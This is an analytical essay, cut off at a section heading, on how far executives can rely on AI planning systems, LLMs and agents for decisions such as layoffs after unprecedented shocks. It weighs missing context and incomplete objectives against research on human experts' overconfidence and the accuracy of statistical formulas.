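# AI recommendations for executive decisions after unprecedented events, when context is missing

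## How AI advises executives, and what an unprecedented event changes

Executives use AI systems to forecast sales, compare plans and, in some companies, recommend actions, which a person may accept, change or refuse. Most of these systems rely on records of ordinary times. An event is unprecedented if those records contain few or no similar events, as was the case with the attacks of September 2001 and the pandemic of 2020. People disagree about how much an AI recommendation is worth in the weeks after such an event.

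Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels. Borders close, and demand for the software falls 40% within a month. Before Friday's board meeting, the finance chief runs the company's planning system, which recommends laying off a third of the staff and stopping work on a new product. Based on the system's figures, the advice is sound, because without the cuts the company would run out of cash in ten months. But in phone calls that week, the largest customer promised the finance chief it would renew if the support team stayed, and an official hinted at wage subsidies. The system has neither piece of information.

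### Three kinds of system

The planning system in this example combines a forecast model with an optimiser. The forecast model learns from past sales, prices and seasons, and produces probabilities for the months ahead. For each action on a list, the optimiser works out how the company would fare in each possible future, weights those results by the probabilities and averages them. It then picks the action *a* with the highest average, Σ *p*(*s*) · *V*(*a*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the forecast probability of future *s*. *V* is the objective, the quantity the company has told the system to raise, such as cash after two years. A fact that is in neither the data nor *V* cannot affect the recommendation.

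Forecasting of this sort is common. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive* (2026), the consulting firm Protiviti found that 77% of finance organisations use AI, with financial forecasting as the leading use. The figure does not measure how many of them also let software choose the action.

An executive can instead ask a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT, which has learned from text and answers questions in words. It draws on its training text, any web pages it looks up, and whatever the executive types or uploads. It therefore has plenty of material on 2001 and 2020 that no company ledger contains, but its only information about the company itself is what the executive supplies. The objective is also looser. Nobody writes down a *V*, so the wording of the question sets the objective, and "how do we survive until spring?" and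 "how do we keep our engineers?" can lead to different advice from the same facts. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) gives the example of Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who has an AI compare his draft strategy with competitors' and give it a letter grade.

An agent is an LLM that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It can query a company's ledger, read contracts, write to a manager, and choose its next step based on the reply. With permission, it can also carry out the plan. *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off* (Sataua, 2026) describes agents from a company called Arist that interview employees, search company data and recommend a remedy. They can collect answers from thousands of employees in 72 hours. Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, expects agents to recommend most large corporate changes within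 a few years, including layoffs, with an executive making the final decision. His forecast should carry less weight because he sells the product.

Still, an agent of this kind could pick up some facts that a planning system or a chat would miss. But employees might not tell it the truth if they could lose their jobs over their answers. Ioffe thinks people are more candid with a machine, but he offers no measurement. Few finance departments use agents at scale. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026* (2026), 8% of finance chiefs reported AI-assisted tools or autonomous agents at scale, a figure that includes software much simpler than agents.

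### What the event does to the odds

The hotel company's forecasting model learned from pairs of an observation, *x*, such as a customer's log-ins, and the outcome that followed, *y*, such as a renewal or a cancellation. It works as long as new pairs resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes past data a poor guide to new cases, and it can happen in more than one way.

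An unprecedented event may push the inputs outside the range of the record, so that *P*(*x*) changes. The company has never been through a 40% fall, so the model has to extend a curve fitted to falls of 5% or 10%. The event may also change what familiar inputs mean, so that *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. Before the borders closed, a hotel that stopped logging in for three weeks had usually gone to a competitor. Now hotels stop logging in because they have no guests, and many will return. This change in meaning is harder to catch because a hotel that has stopped logging in because it has no guests looks exactly like an ordinary lost customer.

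A longer record of past decisions gives an AI only limited help with an unprecedented event. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, has put a non-voting AI named Ada on its investment committee. Capgemini Research Institute reports that Ada analyses 45 years of the firm's deals and agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. But those 45 years include only one event like the September 2001 attacks and one pandemic on the scale of 2020's. Thousands of ordinary deals add almost nothing to what an AI can learn about such an event from a single case, and Ada's agreement with the committee on ordinary deals is weak evidence of how well it would advise after the next one.

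The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the odds, either from how a thing is built, as with dice, or from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty, they do not know the odds, because the case is too unlike others for anyone to count frequencies. In the first month of a pandemic, for example, nobody has enough similar cases to calculate the odds that borders will reopen in three months rather than eighteen.

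The optimiser's formula still needs a *p*(*s*). If the forecasting model supplies one from old data, or an analyst guesses, the result looks as precise as before, with no sign that the probability is less well founded. Some decision theorists, following Leonard Savage, reply that a sensible person can always put a probability on an event, so Knight's distinction is one of degree. The dispute matters less to the finance chief than it may seem, because on either view the number now rests on judgement. She can't estimate the odds any better than the system can, but she can change the number and see whether the recommendation changes too. If the system recommends the same cuts for a three-month closure and an eighteen-month one, not knowing how long the borders will stay closed does little harm.

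### What may be missing

Missing context here means facts that bear on the decision but are absent from the system's data, its prompt or its objective. The hotel company's case involves at least three kinds of missing context, which call for different remedies.

Data on the new situation may not exist yet. Nobody has seen how hotels perform after two months of closure, and only time or a small trial can provide that information. Capgemini Research Institute lists Astut, a start-up that claims to guide leaders through crises without historical data by simulating outcomes with generative AI. A simulation can raise possibilities that an executive had not considered, but it cannot establish how often each outcome occurs, because its own assumptions also need a basis.

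Private information is context that the executive has and the AI system does not, such as a promise a customer made by phone. The executive could in principle type it in, but may not think of it, may not trust the system with it, or may hold it only as an impression. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives to forecast AI's effects, on the premise that the relevant knowledge is highly dispersed and each executive is well informed about one part of the economy. Knowledge about a shock is presumably dispersed in much the same way.

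The objective may also leave out some goals. Suppose the hotel company tells its optimiser to maximise cash after two years, but its founders also want to launch the new product and remain an employer that good engineers will join. More data will not fix this, because a better forecast only makes the system better at raising cash. Any one of these omissions can change the best action from keeping people to dismissing them, or the reverse.

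### Why cuts to staff and investment are a hard case

*Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (Business Today, 2026) reports on an IBM study in which 2,000 chief executives estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention. Typical examples are updating prices, allocating inventory and rerouting shipments. Mistakes in these decisions do little harm and are easy to reverse. A wrong price, for example, slightly reduces margin until someone notices the error in the next day's sales and changes it back.

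Cutting staff differs on each count. Once severance is paid, the exact saving appears in the next payroll. The losses come later and elsewhere in the business. For example, a customer leaves after waiting too long for support, a product comes out a year after its rival, or the engineer who understood the billing code now works elsewhere. Reversing the cut takes time because the company must recruit and train people, and some former staff will not return. Cancelling an investment is similar, since the company keeps the cash this quarter but loses revenue that would have come in two or three years.

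Any AI system that learns from results or works to a deadline can underestimate the losses from layoffs. If its objective is cash after six months, most of the losses come too late to be counted. Even over a longer period, the losses are much harder to measure than the savings, because no company can observe what would have happened if it had kept the people.

A company can therefore gain by learning more before it takes a step that is costly to undo. This gain is the value of waiting. But the hotel company loses cash every month it delays, and a firm that waits too long may have to make deeper cuts or close. Neither cutting now nor waiting is safe by default, so the quality of the recommendation matters a great deal.

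### Cuts that AI recommends and cuts because of AI

News reports about AI and layoffs mostly cover companies that dismiss people because software can do their work, rather than AI that advises executives. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026) lists several. The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited productivity gains from AI. Oracle told regulators that its adoption of AI had led to job cuts. Etsy and Zillow also cut staff in August, but both said AI was not the reason.

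None of this shows whether an AI recommended the cuts. Dorsey may have made his decision without consulting one, and Etsy's managers could have asked one about a cut that had nothing to do with automation. Only cuts that an AI recommends, whatever the motive, are relevant to how much an executive should trust its advice.

The two also differ in how well they have been measured. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reports that nearly a third of companies use AI to reduce headcount, but more than 90% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over three years. There is no comparable count of job cuts made on AI's advice.

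### How far executives already use such advice

The most quoted figures on layoffs come from a weak source. In July 2026 ResumeTemplates.com, a commercial site that offers CV templates, polled 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees and published the results as *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026). It found that 59% said they use AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43% said they had at least occasionally let it make such a decision with no human review. The pollster's wording makes the 43% a share of all 1,000 managers, not of the 59% as IBTimes UK took it, since the other 57% said they never do this. If so, nearly three in four of the managers who use AI for layoffs have let it decide alone (43 out of 59), which is hard to believe. And 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but they can do so only when they review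 the recommendation.

The larger problem is that every respondent already used AI for decisions about their own staff, so the 59% does not describe managers in general. The questions were also about which employees to dismiss. Among managers who use AI for layoffs, 80% have it weigh performance, 57% attendance and 42% salary or cost. After a shock, a company must first decide how many people to dismiss, if any. A poll by MyPerfectResume, another CV site, is slightly more relevant. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 52% of employers use AI to support workforce planning, but that term is very broad.

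The strongest evidence comes from a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, who worked with central banks to question executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American respondents are unpaid, and staff of the Atlanta Federal Reserve verify their identities. In paid online polls of executives, as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors, according to earlier research they cite. They found that 28% of executives do not use AI at work, 41% use it for up to an hour a week, and only 7% use it for more than five hours. The average is 1.5 hours a week.

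Executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, which suggests that they have not handed their decisions to it. But hours of use don't measure influence, and a single consultation before a board meeting could shape a large cut. Use among British executives also rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, so the current figure is probably higher.

*Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (Associations Now, 2026) cites a poll by the technology vendor Confluent, which found that 62% of British executives use AI to make most of their decisions. This figure and the central banks' numbers can both be true only if "use AI to make" includes very light use. Where they conflict, the central banks' sample deserves more weight.

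In August and September 2025, Capgemini Research Institute asked 500 top executives about strategic decisions, including major investments and budget shifts. It found that 17% actively used AI for such decisions and another 42% used it selectively. Only 1% said they follow AI when it contradicts their judgement, and 16% said they override it. Most of the rest go back and forth with the system or take the question to their team. The 1% is probably too low, because Capgemini sells AI services and people tend to describe themselves as independent-minded. Leaders still use AI less for the planning that a shock would call for than for routine tasks. SecurityBrief US reported in May 2026 that 27% of more than 500 American and British leaders use AI for scenario planning and 28% for financial modelling, while 69% use it to search for information.

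Executives seem to trust AI more than they use it. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports an August 2026 survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 US office workers who use AI. Of the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of workers who manage nobody. Peck notes that Charter did not measure whether they follow AI's advice. In IBM's study, 64% of chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. Capgemini Research Institute, however, found that within top management, trust was lowest among chief executives, finance chiefs and operating chiefs, who are most likely to decide on a cut.

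Figures for boards of directors differ even more. Nolen (2026), in *Board AI use rises*, found that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in board work in the previous six months, while PwC's 2026 survey found that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role. Nolen's sample is small, and her research partner sells software to boards. The questions also differ, so a director who once had a chatbot condense a meeting pack might answer yes to Nolen and no to PwC. Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI at all, and most respondents to the survey that Cooper and Morrison (2026) describe in *How boards are using AI today* were unsure.

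## The case that missing context makes the machine's advice unsafe

An AI planning system can do every calculation correctly and still recommend the wrong action, because it lacks a fact or maximises the wrong quantity. Its output looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. For an executive deciding whether to trust the system after a shock, this is a stronger objection than the claim that the AI reasons badly.

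People who advise companies tend to make this point with stories. In *AI may transform business, but human judgment still guides decisions*, Blair Effron describes a board that wanted to know how much to offer for another business. His team gave an AI model a large amount of data, and it suggested a price that seemed low to him. The chief executives of the two companies were on bad terms, which the model couldn't take into account. The other side refused the suggested price and later accepted a higher one. But sellers often refuse a first offer, so the refusal doesn't show that the valuation was wrong, and Effron is paid for the kind of judgement he is defending. An invented example with numbers is more useful because it shows exactly where a missing fact makes the advice go wrong.

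### The rule an optimiser follows

An optimiser picks the action *a* with the highest average value over the possible futures, as the hotel company's planning system did. With the data, *D*, written in, that average is

Σ *P*(*s* | *D*) · *V*(*a*, *s*)

*P*(*s* | *D*) is the probability of a future *s* given the data, and *V* is the objective, as before.

Missing context can spoil either factor. If *D* lacks a relevant fact, the optimiser uses probabilities that a better-informed person would reject. If *V* leaves out a cost, the optimiser gives some actions a better score than they deserve. (The list of actions may also be too short, for instance because nobody added the option of waiting.)

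### Wrong probabilities

Suppose a firm must either dismiss 300 people now or keep everyone. The 300 cost it $24 million a year, and it has enough cash to last two years either way. The slump will last either six months or two years. The table gives the value of the cut over two years, in $ millions, compared with keeping everyone.

| | Six-month slump | Two-year slump |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +12 | +48 |
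| Severance | −6 | −6 |
| Rehiring | −15 | 0 |
| Lost sales | −18 | 0 |
| Net | −27 | +42 |

In the short slump, the firm saves half a year's wages but then has to recruit again, and it loses sales because it has too few people when customers return. In the long slump, demand stays low for the whole two years, so the firm doesn't have to recruit again or lose sales for lack of staff.

Suppose that 60% of comparable slumps in the firm's records were long. The cut is then worth 0.6 × 42 − 0.4 × 27 = +14.4, and the optimiser recommends it. But most customers told the head of sales by phone this week that they have only paused their orders, and an official expects restrictions to end in the spring. If these facts lower the probability of a long slump to 25%, the cut is worth 0.25 × 42 − 0.75 × 27 = −9.75, and the firm should keep everyone under the same rule and costs.

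If *p* is the probability of a long slump, the cut is worth 69*p* − 27. This is zero when *p* is 27/69, or about 39%, so the firm should make the cut if *p* is higher than that and keep everyone if it is lower.

Fairly modest evidence can cross that line. Under Bayes' rule, a new fact multiplies the odds of a long slump by the ratio of its probability in a long slump to its probability in a short one. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, and the break-even odds are 27 to 42, or about 0.64, so a fact about 2.3 times as likely to turn up in a short slump as in a long one would reverse the recommendation. Lowering the probability of a long slump to 25% would take a fact 4.5 times as likely in a short slump. A call from a well-placed official could plausibly count for that much, but so could a false rumour that the executive believes.

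Much missing context wouldn't change the advice. If the phone calls had lowered the probability only to 45%, the cut would still be worth about +4, and the optimiser would still recommend it. Missing context can also favour a cut. If 30% of past slumps were long, the optimiser would recommend keeping everyone, but an executive who knew that the firm's largest customer was close to bankruptcy might be right to dismiss people. After an unprecedented event, the records hold few similar cases, and one new fact can change the odds a lot. The argument from wrong probabilities therefore shows that the advice is unreliable after such an event, but not that it is biased towards layoffs.

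### An incomplete objective

An incomplete objective is worse in one respect, because it favours layoffs. Suppose the finance team sets the optimiser to count wages and severance, which the payroll system records, but not rehiring and lost sales, which it doesn't. The cut now scores 12 − 6 = +6 in a short slump and +42 in a long one, so the optimiser recommends it however likely each slump is. A better forecast cannot correct the mistake. Even with a forecast that was certain the slump would last six months, the optimiser would recommend a cut that loses the firm $27 million.

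A short horizon has the same effect even if nobody forgets a cost. If the objective is cash after six months, the cut scores +6 in both slumps.

An incomplete objective can also make a sensible check misleading. A finance chief who doubts a forecast can change the probability and see whether the recommendation changes. Here the recommendation stays the same at every probability, so she could easily conclude that it is sound however long the slump lasts. To find the error, she would have to ask which costs the objective leaves out.

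Partial omissions are harder to spot. Suppose the team adds rehiring, which the personnel department can estimate, but still leaves out lost sales. The cut now scores −9 in a short slump and +42 in a long one, and the break-even probability of a long slump falls from 39% to about 18%. Even if someone has passed on the news from the phone calls, and the system uses the better figure of 25%, it still recommends the cut, scoring it +3.75 when the true value is −9.75.

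*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) describes the general problem that an objective function only approximates what people want, yet is all the system has to optimise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom it cites, regards this as the failure of AI's "standard model", in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world, but the AI's objective covers only some of them, and resources are limited. The AI can then keep improving the features in its objective by taking resources from the others. The paper gives conditions under which optimising this way indefinitely drives the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

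A single layoff is a milder case, since the firm in the example can lose at most $27 million. The result applies better to a firm that runs the same optimiser every quarter and cuts a little more each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person does better if they can update the objective over time. That would help the firm that cuts every quarter, but an update comes too late once 300 people have left.

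In Effron's second story, a client had to sell one of two units to raise capital, either a volatile, fast-growing one outside its main business or a slower one closer to its mission. An AI-assisted analysis recommended selling the slower unit, while Effron judged it better to sell the volatile one. He admits it is too early to know which was right, but the two answers rested on different goals, since closeness to the mission apparently carried no weight in the analysis.

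People also overlook relevant information. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 redundancies in August 2025 because it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business, according to a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. Nothing in the statement suggests that an AI had recommended the redundancies.

Adding the missing facts and costs may not be enough, according to Faisal Hoque's *No to Decision-Making by Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Hoque writes that an LLM can make good use of the context a leader supplies, but that often nobody has written down the most important things the leader knows about the business. His examples are the trade-offs a leader will and won't accept, and how a particular board and particular customers will take a decision. In the layoff example, the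 customers' reaction affects the lost sales, and the trade-offs determine what belongs in *V*. Hoque doesn't measure how often such knowledge changes a decision, and some of what leaders can't put into words may just be prejudice.

### Theories about what has not happened yet

The missing context discussed so far existed somewhere, in a phone call or in someone's head. Felin and Holweg (2024) go further in *Theory Is All You Need* (*Strategy Science*), arguing that AI is the wrong tool for rare, uncertain decisions even if it has all the available data, because the data that would settle the question does not exist yet.

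Felin and Holweg argue against a view they find in *Prediction Machines*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In that view, data provides information, information allows a prediction, and the prediction feeds the decision. Felin and Holweg accept this for routine, repeated choices. For rare ones, they say, a strategist needs a theory, meaning a causal account of how to get from the present to a situation nobody has seen. The strategist uses the theory to choose an experiment, which produces the missing data.

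Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, agreed. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* estimated that a flying machine would take between one million and ten million years to develop. Anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have bet against powered flight. The Wright brothers studied why earlier attempts had failed and divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested different wings. They believed they could fly before they had the data to support it, and without that belief they would not have run the experiments that produced the data. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and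 evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and argue that new knowledge depends on it.

Felin and Holweg also imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. If asked about Galileo, it would answer that the sun goes round the earth, because most of its texts said so and it could not look through a telescope to check. In their view, an LLM's measure of truth is how often a claim appears in its training text.

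Their argument fits the layoff example well. The 60% figure is based on how long past slumps lasted, whatever caused them. An executive might have a theory that customers stopped buying this time because the borders closed, and that they still want the product. If she is right, orders should recover within weeks wherever borders reopen, which no earlier slump could have shown. She can test the theory by calling twenty customers or watching the first region to reopen.

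But the Wright brothers' belief in flight turned out to be true, and their success doesn't show how often executives with strong beliefs are right. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. This seriously weakens their argument as a reason to overrule a machine. A chief executive who refuses to cut staff because "demand will be back by spring" may have a causal theory, or may simply not want to dismiss people.

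Felin has since offered more evidence in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among strategy scholars. He points to the Ranke-4B models from the University of Zurich, which were trained only on texts written before a cut-off date, such as 1913 or 1946. Training them this way comes close to a real version of the 1633 experiment. Felin says these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and can't reason about the future, but he gives no test results. The models are also tiny by current standards, so their failures would be weak evidence about the best systems.

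A study by Bonelli (2025), which Felin cites, is stronger evidence because it looks at real decisions. Venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics shifted their money towards start-ups that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting outcomes that followed past patterns, but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. These investors were choosing start-ups in ordinary times, so the study doesn't show what happens to staff after a shock, but it does suggest that advice built on past cases can lead experienced people to favour whatever looks familiar.

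Felin also objects that AI learns what works on average across many cases, which may be wrong for a particular firm. In the layoff example, 60% is an average over slumps with different causes, most of which probably had nothing to do with closed borders. Still, an average is a reasonable starting point for an executive who knows nothing special about her own case.

### How far LLMs can reason about new cases

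Felipe Csaszar, who also took part in the debate, answers that humans, too, learn only from the past. He argues that a system can still be useful if it can turn old material into useful ideas about a new situation. It could do this by searching through far more options than a team could, or by combining an LLM with forecasting models. Several AI agents could also argue over a plan, with one proposing it, another attacking it and others playing competitors and customers. In his view, the system doesn't have to think as people do, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings. Csaszar cites a study of his own in which experienced investors rated business plans written by an LLM above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. That is evidence that LLMs can write convincing plans, but the investors judged the plans before anyone had carried them out.

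Felin and Holweg's evidence about reasoning is also out of date. In 2024 they wrote that LLMs repeat memorised answers, and cited research in which slightly rewording a well-known puzzle made an LLM fail. They named a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet as a test of whether AI can solve problems that are new to it. From late 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored far higher on those puzzles than earlier LLMs had, with OpenAI's o3 among the first. Felin and Holweg's general claim that an LLM cannot solve new problems is now hard to defend, though they did allow that future systems might reproduce the human reasoning they describe.

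An LLM can also supply the theory in the layoff example. If an executive asks why hotels stop logging in when borders close, it can draw on training text about 2001 and 2020 to explain that the hotels may return. It can suggest calling customers to check, and an agent with the right tools could contact them itself. An LLM is much better placed here than the planning system, which can draw only on the firm's past slumps.

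Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, says that LLMs can detect that one event often follows another, but are much weaker at working out what causes what in a new setting. She also says they can be surprisingly poor at detecting when information is missing, even though they are good at finding a detail buried in a long document. Most of the studies she relies on date from 2023 to 2025 and tested older models, so this weakness may have shrunk. If it persists, it is serious for an executive, because an LLM that doesn't detect a gap won't ask for the missing information, such as what was said in last week's phone calls.

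Some layoffs require more causal reasoning than others. The introduction to the journal's special issue on the subject, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), sorts strategic tasks into four levels. At the lowest, a firm asks what will happen if a trend continues. At the second, it asks what a familiar action will cause, and at the third, what an action would do in conditions it has never faced. At the highest, it builds a new causal model of how a business could work. The introduction puts "adjusting capacity, inventory, or hiring" to projected demand at the lowest level, where AI is strongest. That seems right for a seasonal dip. In the first month after borders close, though, the firm has no trend to project. Laying off the same 300 people becomes a third-level decision, because its value depends on why customers left and what would bring them back.

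Part of Felin and Holweg's argument still holds. An LLM can't take account of a promise nobody has told it about or observe a recovery that hasn't started, however well it reasons. It can suggest several plausible theories of the slump, but choosing between them takes new facts from outside its training text. Frequencies from past slumps are a poor substitute for those facts when the causes differ.

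The other difficulty is slow feedback. In a puzzle, a wrong theory fails quickly and the system can try another, but a firm that dismisses 300 people has to wait months for the results. Csaszar, the most optimistic about AI in this exchange, calls the lack of clear feedback the main obstacle to teaching strategy to AI. He would keep human oversight where the stakes are high and the feedback is weak, and both conditions apply to a layoff after a shock.

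The executive won't necessarily decide better than the machine. She can't foresee the recovery either, and she gets no better feedback on the people she dismissed. Her advantage is that she has facts the machine lacks and knows which goals matter to the firm. Karim Lakhani, another participant, grants that LLMs lack true causal reasoning but says that executives seldom use it either and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He argues that the fair comparison is between an AI and a fallible human expert.

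## The case that executives are the weaker judges

Psychologists have been making Lakhani's fair comparison, between a machine and a fallible human expert, since the 1950s. Their results mostly favour the machine, even when it is only a short formula worked out by hand.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them, usually with weights based on how earlier cases turned out. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same task, such as predicting which prisoners would break parole or which students would get good grades. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

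In studies comparing experts with formulas, the experts have often matched the formulas' accuracy but seldom exceeded it. Grove and Meehl counted 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts in 8, and the two were about level in the other 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%.

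Grove and Meehl attributed the experts' eight wins to chance and to the experts having more information than the formula. An executive with private information claims the same advantage, but more information doesn't always help. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formula when the information included an interview with the person being judged. A finance chief who spends a week calling customers is also conducting interviews, and may give a warm conversation too much weight.

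A simple formula can be more accurate than human judges. In a 1965 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and asked which patients were psychotic and which neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

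The usual explanation is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer varies with mood, fatigue and the case they saw last. How the formula weights the facts seems to matter less. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that formulas giving every fact equal weight often beat experts too, provided someone had picked relevant facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

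### The broken leg

Meehl also raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. An observer who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one.

Executives who override a machine usually believe they have seen a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied to this argument in the journal *Science*. They agreed that an expert who changed the formula's answer only for real broken legs would beat the formula. In the studies they reviewed, however, experts who could see and change the formula's answer found far too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right.

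In one of those studies, clinicians used intelligence-test results to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disease. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the rule and 75% when they could see its answer, so they would have done better still by always copying it.

Surprisingly few false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. An expert spots all four real exceptions, which are among the formula's mistakes, and reverses those predictions. She also reverses 12 others on a hunch no better than chance. Ten of those 12 will have been right, so in all she corrects six mistakes and makes ten new ones, which lowers the score from 80 to 76.

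The same reasoning gives a rough standard for the firm that must either dismiss 300 people or keep everyone. Suppose the executive refuses the cut because of something she has heard. If her information is as good as the phone calls that lowered the probability of a long slump to 25%, refusing gains the firm $9.75 million on average. If it is worthless, the probability of a long slump is still 60%, and refusing costs the firm $14.4 million on average. Refusing therefore benefits the firm on average only if her information is as good as the phone calls at least about 60% of the time (14.4 ÷ 24.15).

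Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought experts might gain an advantage if they changed the formula's answer less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

### Whether a pandemic is a broken leg

A pandemic is like a broken leg because both are undoubted facts that a forecast fitted to ordinary conditions doesn't account for. An executive who sets such a forecast aside in the first week of a pandemic is responding to a real exception.

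But a broken leg also lets us predict that the man will stay at home. Closed borders are a reason to distrust the 60% figure, but they don't show whether a firm should dismiss 300 people. The right figure could be 25% or 90%, and the cut breaks even at 39%. An executive who reasons that "the model has never seen this, so we should keep everyone" has a good reason to doubt the model, but she hasn't justified keeping everyone. Nor would that doubt justify cutting jobs if the model had recommended keeping people.

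The pandemic is also public knowledge. Anyone can describe it to an LLM, and an analyst can add a pandemic scenario to a planning system, so knowing about it gives the executive no lasting advantage.

Some narrower facts come much closer to Meehl's example. In March 2020 Italy banned most dismissals for economic reasons, and a planning system that didn't know this could recommend job cuts the firm could not legally make. A signed renewal from the largest customer is nearly as good a reason to override the system. A promise by phone is weaker, because the customer may not know in March what it will be able to afford in June. An executive's feeling that demand will return by spring is weaker still, and is the kind of exception Dawes, Faust and Meehl had in mind.

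### How sure finance chiefs are

Executives who can judge the uncertainty of their own forecasts would be better at telling a hunch from a decisive fact that the AI lacks. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, tested whether finance chiefs and other senior finance executives in the United States knew how uncertain their forecasts were. In 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011, they collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the following year. Each executive gave an expected return and a range that they thought the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

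The true return should fall between the low and high figures 80% of the time. It did so 36.3% of the time.

| | Below the range | Inside the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-judged ranges | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters of above-median expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

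The ranges were much too narrow. On average they spanned 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2. When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but by far too little, and they did worst in those quarters. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. One survey included a mental calculation about compound growth, and the executives who got it badly wrong were no more overconfident than the rest.

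The surveys cover the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and these turbulent quarters are the most relevant to a shock. But the 13,300 forecasts predicted only 40 market returns, over one-year periods that overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 13,300 separate tests. The 36% figure remains well below 80% after the researchers allow for this. Usually only 5–8% of those invited replied, though Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

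Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs also gave implausibly narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects, which they might be expected to know much better than the stock market, since predicting the market isn't their job. Those who were most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their projects too. The firms of these overconfident executives also invested more and carried more debt, although the data can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

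Experience only partly corrects executives' overconfidence. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts over 12 years, found that executives' expected returns were neither too high nor too low on average, but their ranges were still far too narrow. According to the paper, as quoted in the trade magazine Benefits Canada, executives whose range had missed the true return widened the next one by about 7.5 percentage points, but needed to widen it by another 23.1 to get it right. Even executives with the longest record of forecasts never widened their ranges enough.

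Overconfidence of this kind makes an executive act too readily on whatever view she holds, whether that is to cut jobs or keep them. She will override the AI on weak evidence and see little value in waiting, because if she is sure the slump will last two years, she expects to learn nothing from another month. But none of these surveys included an AI, and a forecasting model fitted to calm years can produce ranges that are just as narrow.

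### Cutting because others cut

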